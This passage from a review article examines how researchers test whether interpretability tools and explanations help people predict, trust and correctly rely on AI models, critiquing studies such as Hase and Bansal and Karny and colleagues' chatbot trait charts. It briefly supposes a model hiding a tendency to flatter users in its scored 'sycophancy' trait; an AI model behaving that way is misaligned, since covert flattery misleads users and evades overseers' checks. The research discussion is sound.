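- Composite, which combines the other four.

The table shows the gains in percentage points. Every response counts twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

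| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3* | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two gains with an asterisk are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no explanation worked, so the evidence for LIME and Prototype is modest. The evidence that the others fail is also weak, because most confidence intervals extend about 10 points in each direction. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations, but no group looked at the examples a second time without them, so practice could explain some of it. Practice can't have helped much, though, since several methods brought almost no gain.

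One example from the study shows how a correct explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. The model rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the explanation method Anchor gave the presence of "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. Participants then had to predict the model's rating after "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and "rich" with "vibrant". Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited sentence. The model rated the edited sentence as negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions across all explanation methods were right.

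### Feeling helped and being helped

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for whether it showed them why the model "thought what it did". For the income data, they rated the Composite explanations 5.10, second only to LIME, but these explanations raised accuracy by only 0.3 points.

Hase and Bansal compared each rating in the counterfactual test with whether the participant's prediction was correct. For film reviews, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. The range for the income data was almost the same. These ranges are compatible with either no relationship or a moderately useful one. The study therefore shows that a high rating is poor evidence that somebody can now predict the model, although it doesn't prove that ratings are worthless.

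### When the model is simple enough to calculate

A person could also predict a model's output by doing its arithmetic. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested how well this works in four experiments with 3,800 people. The model estimated the prices of New York apartments by adding up weighted features, for example $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw a version with two features and others saw one with eight. Half of each group also saw the weights, and the other half saw the model as a black box. All versions gave the same estimates for the apartments in the main comparison.

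Participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment. The group that saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed most accurately, as expected. The group that saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 new people and lower apartment prices had the same result. Showing people the weights therefore helped them predict the model only when there were few weights, and a language model has billions.

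People who could predict the model's output were not better at noticing its mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced it. Participants who could see the model's weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than participants who could not. The difference nearly disappeared in the fourth experiment, when participants saw a note about the odd layout, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. A good mental model of a system includes knowing when it will be wrong, which people's accuracy in predicting it on ordinary cases does not measure.

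### Predicting a single feature

Researchers have also asked whether people can predict one small part of a large network's computation. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested this for image-recognition networks. Participants looked at reference images that strongly activate a feature, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

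Some references were synthetic images optimised to activate the feature as much as possible, which researchers use as an interpretability tool. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with these images, compared with 50% for guessing. But they chose correctly 92% of the time when the references were ordinary photographs, and were also faster and more confident. Without the photographs for comparison, the 82% would have looked like a success for the synthetic images.

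If a feature responds to photographs of dogs on lawns, the photographs alone don't show whether it detects the dog or the grass. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore made two versions of an image, each with a different patch covered, and asked people which version would change the activation less. This is counterfactual simulation for a single feature. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) describes a similar task with 191 people, some of whom saw no visualisations, so that researchers could calculate how much the visualisations helped.

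The usual test for sparse autoencoder features in language models gives a judge a written description of a feature, such as "names of restaurants", and asks the judge to predict which texts will activate it. The judge is now usually another language model, and people mostly check its work on a small sample. For *C²R* (2026), three people made 450 such predictions each, covering 30 features. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, matched them 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74. If most texts leave a feature inactive, two judges can easily reach a high match rate by nearly always answering "no".

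In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated the plausibility of 40 feature interpretations. One agreed with the automatic score about which were good enough in 38 cases, and the other in 37. These ratings are experts' subjective judgements, and the results of Hase and Bansal suggest caution about treating them as a test of understanding. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recruited five PhD students, but only to assess the tool's usability.

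Forced-choice tests have also been automated. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra chooses which of two images activates a sparse autoencoder feature more, for 5,000 pairs per combination of dataset and image encoder. Cost alone doesn't rule out human judges for such a task. The study of neuron descriptions in *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid online workers 5 cents, plus a 1-cent fee, for each judgement, which took about 15 seconds. At that price, one human answer for each of the 5,000 pairs would cost $300 per combination.

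Software can rank explanations roughly as people would even if it doesn't reproduce how hard people find them to use. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) aims only for the ranking. It trains an algorithm on the prediction task, using the same information a person would get, and checks the resulting rankings against human results, including those of Hase and Bansal. A person may overlook half the numbers in a display, though, whereas an algorithm or a language model can use all of them.

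Written explanations by chatbots pose a further problem because people fill the gaps in them differently. Suppose a model says that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys have shorter lives. This implies that the model should say yes if asked whether a human would outlive a monkey. It doesn't imply an answer about a tortoise, although most people would have a guess. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) therefore asks annotators whether the explanation logically implies an answer to the new question. It defines precision as the share of these implied answers that the model gives. Asking about logical implication makes the annotators more consistent, but it measures what follows from the explanation more than what a typical user would take from it.

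Predicting when a feature will activate is also easier than predicting what a chatbot will say. Someone might know exactly which texts activate a restaurant feature without knowing which restaurant the chatbot will recommend. In two studies from the MIT Media Lab, researchers asked ordinary users to predict a chatbot's traits, which is closer to predicting what it will do.

### Predicting a chatbot from its instructions

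In the first study, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. Karny and colleagues then asked them to predict its traits on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as sycophantic to honest. After that, 42 of them saw the sunburst chart of the tool's scores, and the other 38 saw definitions of the traits. Everyone then had 10 minutes to chat and could revise the instructions.

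The researchers split each scale into its two ends, giving 16 traits, and dropped "toxic" because no chatbot scored on it. Participants' predictions differed significantly from the tool's scores on 11 of the remaining 15. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest, factual, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias. Two smaller differences don't fit, since participants also expected their chatbots to be less respectful and more antisocial than they scored.

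The figure of 11 out of 15 overstates the number of errors. Each participant answered eight questions, and someone who predicts too much honesty will usually also predict too little sycophancy on the same scale. Three of the eight scales produced two errors each in this way, and the other five produced one each.

The size of the errors also depends on how the tool defines its scale. A score of 1 is the highest value the researchers obtained from instructions written to express a trait as strongly as possible. Participants had no way of knowing this, so one who rated her chatbot 8 out of 10 for honesty may have had in mind the same behaviour that the tool scored at 0.4. The researchers also noticed that shorter instructions got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a participant who wrote at length could get a lower score for an equally honest chatbot.

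Correlations avoid this problem because they don't depend on where a scale begins or ends. Participants' predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, and the correlation for empathy was 0.68. Participants who expected their chatbots to be more empathetic usually had chatbots that scored higher on empathy, so they had a reasonable idea of how instructions affect the model.

Participants didn't repeat their predictions after seeing the chart, so the study can't show whether it improved their predictions. They did report how confident they were that they could predict unintended behaviour, and the chart made no detectable difference to that confidence.

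### The effect on trust in the first study

According to the abstract, the interface significantly increased trust. After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 in the control group (p = 0.042).

This is weak evidence that the chart was responsible. The group that saw the chart already reported somewhat more trust before it appeared, though not significantly more. The increase in trust did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). Karny and colleagues write that both groups followed similar trajectories to different endpoints, but that requires different starting points. The comparison of trust after the chat was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance. If the ten were independent and the chart had no effect, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant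 result.

Participants rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they didn't use it to redesign their chatbots. People with the chart wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions and people without it wrote 1.58, so most never revised them. Ten minutes may have been too short for both chatting and revising, as several participants complained. Building an emotional-support chatbot was also an easy assignment, since most sensible instructions would produce an acceptable one.

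### Following the traits through a conversation

The second study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, preprint, May 2026), was larger and tested predictions with the chart on screen. Its 246 participants each had two sessions with a Llama 3.1 model. In each session, they read the chatbot's instructions, rated six traits from −10 to 10 (empathy, toxicity, romanticness, sycophancy, sophistication and roboticness), chatted for 10 minutes, and then rated the traits again.

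Nobody saw a chart in the first session, which served as a baseline. For the second session, the researchers assigned people at random to one of three groups:

- No chart (81 people): a list of the traits with definitions.
- Fixed chart (85 people): a sunburst of the scores computed from the instructions, which stayed the same throughout the chat.
- Updating chart (80 people): a sunburst that changed after every message, with a graph of each trait's history and a cue that pointed out the largest change.

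Each participant talked to a helpful assistant in one session and a bold, opinionated role-play character in the other, and the order varied between participants.

The main outcome was calibration error, the typical distance between a participant's ratings and the tool's scores. After rescaling both to run from −1 to 1, the researchers squared the difference for each trait, averaged the six squares and took the square root:

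error = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ]

An error of 0.6 means a participant was typically 6 points from the tool's score on the original scale. In the first session, errors before the chat were 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-play character. After the chat, they rose to 0.64 and 0.69, measured against the average score over the conversation.

The second-session results are differences in calibration error, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). Negative values mean the group with the chart, or with the updating chart, was closer to the tool's scores.

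| When participants rated | Scores used for comparison | Either chart vs none | Updating vs fixed chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | From the instructions | −0.49 | – |
| After the chat | From the instructions | −0.34 | not significant |
| After the chat | At the last message | −0.35 | not significant |
| After the chat | Average over the chat | −0.36 | −0.32 |

All the differences between the charts and no chart are statistically significant. They are modest. With a d of −0.36, a random person with a chart would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time. (Elsewhere, the paper gives an average error of 0.33 for people with a chart. This is hard to reconcile with such a modest effect, or with the paper's choice of someone with an error of 0.53 as an example of low error.)

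The advantage of the updating chart is less certain. It appears in only one of three comparisons after the chat (p = 0.037), and a standard correction for three tests would require a value below about 0.017. Karny and colleagues argue that the average over the chat is the natural standard, because participants had to judge the whole conversation. That is reasonable, but they didn't preregister the choice. An earlier abstract, *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency* (2026), reported effects for the charts from −0.34 to −0.49 instead of singling out one measure. The study also can't separate the effects of the changing sunburst, the history graph and the cues, because they always appeared together.

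### Assistant and role-play character

In the first session, participants' ratings were further from the scores for the role-play character than for the assistant, both before and after the chat. In the second session, the charts helped mainly in the role-play condition (p = 0.024 for the interaction).

Karny and colleagues suggest that the role-play character is harder to judge because its traits shift more during a conversation. In simulated chats, a message designed to bring out a trait changed its score by 0.25 on average for the role-play character and 0.23 for the assistant. The difference is statistically significant but seems too small to explain much. The study also used only one set of instructions for each persona, so the results may reflect those particular instructions more than any general difference between assistants and characters.

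### Confidence and trust in the second study

Over the study, people without a chart became more confident that they could predict what the model would do, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. People with a chart showed no significant increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts temper overconfidence. That could be true, but they report no test that directly compares the two groups' changes. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the groups differ.

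The same caution applies to trust, which rose by 0.27 points in the group without a chart but not significantly in the others. If anything, this is the opposite of the first study's result, where trust was higher with the chart. The two studies don't establish that showing people trait scores makes them trust a chatbot more or less.

### What counted as the right answer

Both studies used the tool's own scores as the right answer. Participants with a chart could therefore get closer to those scores by learning the display, even if the scores were inaccurate and the participants understood the chatbot no better.

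The problem is clearest for the ratings before the chat. Participants who were given a chart could see the sunburst while they filled in the form, and its scores were the right answers. Karny and colleagues describe this measure as mainly a comprehension check, though they still count it as improved anticipation in their abstract. The measure breaks the rule Hase and Bansal followed, that an explanation must not reveal the output participants have to predict. The effect was only about half a standard deviation, so many participants evidently didn't copy the chart.

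Karny and colleagues argue that participants could not just read off the answers for the ratings after the chat, because they had to form an impression of the whole conversation. If participants with the updating chart had copied its last version, their ratings should have been especially close to the scores at the last message, but they were not significantly closer than the ratings of participants with the fixed chart. Participants could still have remembered a series of readings and averaged them, which is also a way of learning the display.

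People also learn from a chart how the tool uses its scale. Someone who notices that most traits score well below the maximum can reduce her error by giving less extreme ratings, without learning anything about this chatbot. A control group that saw a chart for a different chatbot would help separate learning about the scale from learning about the chatbot.

P224's case shows why it matters what counts as the right answer. P224, who had the updating chart, asked the role-play character for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. They ignored the chart, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The tool's empathy score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues count this as a large error by P224, although they acknowledge that the replies seem supportive on the surface. If empathy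 means how the chatbot treats the person it is talking to, P224 may have been right and the tool wrong.

P146 had the fixed chart, which showed slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". The later scores, which P146 couldn't see, had turned negative after P146 changed the subject to personal finance. P146's impression matched those scores, and such agreement would support the tool if it held across many conversations.

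In the first session, no participant had a chart, and their ratings were further from the scores after 10 minutes of reading the chatbot's replies than before. The replies may have misled people about the model, or people may have learned something about the chatbot's behaviour that the scores miss.

### How the researchers validated the scores

Karny and colleagues checked their scores in both studies, more thoroughly in the second. Each time, they had another model write instructions at set trait levels. In the second study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 sets per trait, with levels from 1 to 10. The requested level accounted for at least 90% of the variation in the scores for all six traits. In the first study, it accounted for less than 60% for sycophancy and even less for hallucination. Participants' apparent errors on those two traits could therefore partly be errors of the tool.

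Three people, one of them an author, also rated 60 of the new sets of instructions. Their ratings differed from the requested level by an average of about one point on the 10-point scale, so Claude had mostly written what the researchers asked for.

Both checks are good evidence that the scores reflect how empathetic or toxic a chatbot is instructed to be. The scores also have some link to behaviour, because the researchers built the trait vectors from replies in which a language-model judge had confirmed the trait. But nobody checked whether the scores during a conversation matched the replies that followed.

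The software calculates its scores at the end of the user's message, before the model replies. A message about a bereavement could therefore raise the empathy score through its topic alone, even if the reply is cold. In simulated conversations, messages designed to bring out a trait usually moved its score in the intended direction, which Karny and colleagues present as evidence that the scores capture changes in behaviour. But the test measured only the scores, so it can't separate a change in the chatbot from a change of topic. Some scores also hardly moved. Messages meant to make the assistant sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by 0.06, where 1 is the maximum.

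Karny and colleagues chose not to score the replies because the text might not show what the model is doing. For example, a model could tend to please the user without writing anything obviously flattering. If so, checking whether the sycophancy score agrees with readers' judgments would be too narrow a test. The hidden tendency should still affect other behavior, such as how readily the model gives in when the user later insists on a mistake, and researchers could check whether the score predicts that behavior.

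The validation therefore shows that the chart summarises a chatbot's instructions, but not that its scores accurately describe a conversation. In MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn says that participants "incorrectly predicted [the chatbot's] personality on 11 of the 15 traits". More precisely, they incorrectly predicted what the tool would report for those traits.

In an independent test, people who can't see the scores would read each conversation and rate the chatbot's behaviour. If users with a chart agreed with these readers more than users without one did, the chart would have helped them judge the chatbot's behaviour more accurately. Karny and colleagues have published their data, so if the conversations are included, other researchers could run this test without recruiting new users. A forward simulation test would require a new study, in which participants would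 see a message and two possible replies and pick the one they expect from the chatbot.

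## Whether trust follows the system's reliability

Even if the trait chart increased trust in the first study by Karny and colleagues, it helped people only if they would otherwise have trusted their chatbots too little.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a chatbot's answer. People may accept answers they don't trust when they are in a hurry, or check what a chatbot they trust says about a medicine. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust or reliance matches the system's reliability.

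If researchers know which outputs are right, they can calculate two rates:

- Overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that people accept.
- Underreliance is the share of right outputs that people reject.

Researchers have studied underreliance less, although it can do as much harm, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out.

### Why a higher acceptance rate can mean worse decisions

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Its users first work without explanations and then with them:

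| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 18 |
| All answers accepted | 90 | 97 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 1.25% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 81% |

The last row is calculated by assuming that users correct every wrong answer they reject and replace every right answer they reject with a wrong one. Without explanations, they keep 76 right answers and correct 6 wrong ones. With explanations, they keep 79 and correct only 2. They therefore accept 7 more answers when given explanations, but finish with 81 right answers instead of 82.

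Whether explanations help depends on how often users can correct the wrong answers they reject. If they correct a share c of them, they end up with 76 + 6c right answers without explanations and 79 + 2c with them. These totals are equal at c = 0.75. Users who can correct only half of the wrong answers they reject would do slightly better with explanations (80 against 79), even though they accept more wrong answers.

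### How researchers measure calibration

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 papers on systems ranging from baggage scanners to self-driving cars. It excludes studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether an increase in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is.

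Most of the 96 papers compared people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one. This shows whether people can tell the systems apart, but they may still trust both too much. For example, people might expect 95% accuracy from a system that is 90% accurate, and 85% from one that is 60% accurate. They would have ranked the two correctly but badly overestimated the worse one. Other papers correlated trust with reliability, which has a similar weakness because trust can rise and fall with reliability while always being too high.

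Only 18 papers compared what people did with what they should have done. In one, participants could search images for dangerous vehicles themselves or leave the job to software. The researchers knew how reliable the software was, so they could work out how many images a participant should delegate. Even so, the number of images delegated measures reliance more directly than trust, because people may delegate just to save themselves work.

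Counting how often people agree with a system can also overstate how much they rely on it, since they might have given the same answer anyway. Some researchers therefore ask for a person's own answer first, then show the system's answer and record whether the person switches. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) combines this measure with trust ratings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) records both how often people use an AI system's predictions and how much they say they rely on it.

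Across the 96 papers, people generally trusted reliable systems more than unreliable ones, but some studies found too much trust in poor systems and too little in good ones. Explanations had mixed results. Displaying the system's confidence often helped, though in some studies it increased people's workload or misled them when the confidence was unreliable.

### Explanations and reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, mostly of systems that don't generate text. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Atf and Lewis call this "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in the body, and it is weak on the scale they use. At that correlation, differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

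The narrow interval is for the average correlation, and correlations vary much more between individual studies. About 78% of that variation reflects real differences rather than sampling error (I²). The estimated variance of the true correlations is 0.009, so if they are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them lie between 0.01 and 0.38. Explanations may therefore be associated with clearly higher trust in some settings and almost no difference in others.

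The pooled figure is also less reliable than it looks. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with methods such as interviews, so it's unclear where some of the correlations came from. More importantly, a correlation with trust doesn't show whether people trusted the systems that were reliable.

People may even respond to an explanation that tells them nothing. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took this idea from an older experiment at a library photocopier, where 60% of people let a stranger go first when the stranger gave no reason, and 93% did when the stranger added "because I have to make copies".

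Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app still recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and the third got real ones, which mentioned calories and body mass index and stated how certain the system was.

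| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Even with 10 people per group, the difference in trust between no explanation and an empty one is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference in salad choices could be. The groups are also too small to show that empty explanations work as well as real ones. Choosing the salad might have helped the mother lose weight, so it wasn't clearly a mistake, and the study therefore measured compliance rather than overreliance.

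Still, Eiband and colleagues sensibly recommend that later experiments include a group that gets an empty explanation. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content of an explanation or to its presence. The trait definitions that Karny and colleagues showed their control group partly served this purpose.

The content of an explanation can also unfairly lower people's opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that either made sense to humans or didn't. Participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. This matters for interpretability tools because an accurate model may well use features that look odd to people.

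### Accepting right and wrong suggestions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, with about 100 people per condition. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive, with help from a model that was right about 84% of them. The third task had 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, and the model got 65% of them right. Everyone who had the model's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer.

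Explanations didn't significantly improve final accuracy in any task. For beer reviews, people got 89% right with the confidence score alone and 88% with an explanation of the recommended answer. The two figures are close because explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation, which raised their accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. The same happened with the logic questions.

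Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the recommendation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the model's mistakes in this task and then learned to rely on it less.

The explanations may have had little to add to the confidence scores. In each set of reviews, the model made eight mistakes, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so a participant who double-checked only those 25 would have looked at nearly all the errors.

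On the logic questions, 63% of participants who saw explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. The explanations also argued for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. The two groups' accuracy hardly differed (p = 0.87), so asking people whether the tool helped them would have given the wrong impression of its effect on their decisions.

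*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested whether making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion reduces overreliance. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well the 199 people in the analysis picked the ingredient.

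| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but overall accuracy barely changed. By a rough estimate from the published averages, people who had to think first were correct about 67% of the time on meals where the AI was right, compared with about 72% for those who saw the explanation immediately. They probably rejected more good suggestions along with the bad ones, which would explain why accuracy barely changed.

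A low rate of overreliance isn't always a sign of good judgement either. Among people who saw the explanation immediately, those who said they enjoy hard thinking accepted 77% of the AI's wrong choices, while those who enjoy it less accepted 50%. Yet both groups were correct on just 8% to 9% of the meals the AI got wrong, because the second group made more mistakes of its own.

### Explanations and sources from language models

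In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested what makes people accept right and wrong answers from language models. They had 308 people answer eight two-choice questions with help from an invented assistant called Theta. Theta's answers, which the researchers prepared in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, were right half the time. They came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources.

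An explanation here means details that support the answer, such as population figures. It isn't an account of what the model computed.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

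(The last column is the average of the published accuracies for right and wrong answers.) Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer got the question right, as in the invented example above.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. The increase for right answers is clear (p = 0.002). The 4.6-point increase for wrong answers is less certain on its own, since a rough interval calculated from the percentages runs from −2 to 11 points. They found no evidence that explanations affected acceptance differently for right and wrong answers, which supports their conclusion but doesn't prove it.

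Explanations also raised final accuracy slightly, because people accepted many more right answers and only a few more wrong ones. More overreliance therefore doesn't always mean worse decisions. But the explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants rated the justification for right answers 5.52 out of 7 and that for wrong answers 5.51.

Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right and people who didn't got 24.2%. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

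Participants also noticed some contradictions. One of Theta's explanations put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier.

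The acceptance rates for wrong answers overstate how much Theta misled people. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so many participants would have been wrong without help. This also explains why people accepted Theta's bare answers more often when the answers were wrong.

Which type of response works best depends on how accurate the system is. In the experiment, Theta was right half the time, and responses with sources alone worked best. If people accepted answers at the same rates from a model that was right 80% of the time, they would get about 65% right with sources alone, 66% with explanations alone and 69% with both.

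People can also adopt a chatbot's errors without accepting its whole answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's responses and checked how much of it ended up in participants' finished work. The 77 participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). The participants who overrelied the most often pasted whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task carefully. Some hesitated over the misinformation but used it anyway, which the finished work alone wouldn't have shown.

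Explanations can also reduce overreliance, as the book reviews showed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* also cites a study titled *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*.

### When higher trust shows that a tool is better

Developers who cite higher trust as evidence for a tool are making an argument with several steps:

1. The tool makes people trust the system more.
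2. People who trust the system more rely on it more.
3. The extra reliance gains them more right answers than it costs them in errors they would otherwise have corrected.
4. The tool therefore improves their decisions.

A claim that the tool raises trust needs a comparison with an uninformative display, because an empty explanation may raise trust too. The link from trust to reliance is also uncertain. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its wrong ingredient choices, but not significantly more of its right ones. Trust also didn't correlate with how often people followed the AI's complete suggestion of what to replace and what to use instead.

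Whether extra reliance pays off depends on the system and its users. It pays off if

extra right answers accepted > c × extra wrong answers accepted

where c is again the share of rejected errors that users can correct. In the invented example, the tool gained 3 right answers and added 4 accepted errors, so it did harm if users could correct more than three-quarters of the errors they rejected.

Higher trust is therefore good evidence for a tool when people previously trusted an accurate system too little, because they can then accept many more right answers while overlooking few errors. It can also be good evidence when users cannot correct the errors they notice. When the system makes many mistakes that users could fix, higher trust may be a warning sign.

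A tool can also work by lowering trust. For example, the TalkTuner users who lost trust over stereotyped answers reacted reasonably. To test whether a tool makes trust follow reliability, researchers could try it with a reliable and an unreliable version of the same system. A good tool would raise trust in the reliable version, lower it in the unreliable one, or both.

### Steering and activation readings

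None of the experiments on steering or activation readings described above measured how often people accepted known errors. Kirk and colleagues came closest, but they asked participants how much they relied on the model instead of counting the mistakes participants accepted. Other experiments may have measured this.

The missing measurement matters most for steering that changes a model's manner, because warmth could make people accept more answers without making the answers better. *The Decision to Verify* examines how a chatbot's warmth affects whether people check its answers, but it doesn't use activation steering. Researchers could use steering to present the same right and wrong answers in a warm and a cold tone, then count how many right and wrong answers people accept in each tone.

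An experiment on activation readings would need answers already known to be right or wrong and a gauge meant to warn of errors, such as a hallucination score. One group would see the real reading for each answer, a second would see a reading taken from a different answer, and a third would see no gauge. If the real readings helped, the first group would reject more wrong answers than the other two without rejecting more right ones.

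## Whether people perform tasks better with the tools

If a tool helps people accept a system's right answers and reject its wrong ones, they should also do their work better. Researchers can test this by giving participants a task with known answers and counting how many each participant gets right. Whether the result counts as an improvement depends on what the researchers compare it with.

### Three comparisons

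An explained AI gives people a recommendation together with an explanation. Researchers can compare the people who use it with:

- people who do the task alone;
- people who get the same recommendations without explanations;
- the AI alone, meaning the score people would get by accepting every recommendation.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked 102 participants to look at photographs of 24 meals and decide whether fat made up more than a stated percentage of the nutrients. The researchers randomly assigned 18 people to work alone, 19 to see recommendations from a simulated AI, and 65 to see recommendations with explanations. The people with explanations got 74% of the answers right.

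| Compared with | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 46% | +28 points |
| People with unexplained AI | 68% | +6 points |
| The AI alone | 75% | −1 point |

Of the 28-point difference, 22 points came from the recommendations and 6 from the explanations. If people given only the recommendations had also scored 74%, explained AI would still have beaten people alone by 28 points, even though the explanations would have contributed nothing. People would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

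Each question had two possible answers, and the people who worked alone did no better than guessing. A large improvement over people working alone can therefore reflect how hard the questions are more than how good the tool is.

Each comparison suits a different decision. A clinic that has no AI may want to know whether people perform better with explained AI than with no AI. A developer of an interpretability tool needs the comparison with unexplained AI, which isolates the effect of the explanations. The comparison with the AI alone matters when the AI could do the job without a person, though the law may still require a person to decide.

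### What explanations add to recommendations

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, cover the comparisons with people alone and with unexplained AI. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled nine articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27. To combine different tasks, both use the standardised mean difference:

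SMD = (average score with explained AI − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.5 means that AI with explanations raised the average score by 5 percentage points. The table gives each SMD with its 95% confidence interval.

| Explained AI compared with | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag |
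|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
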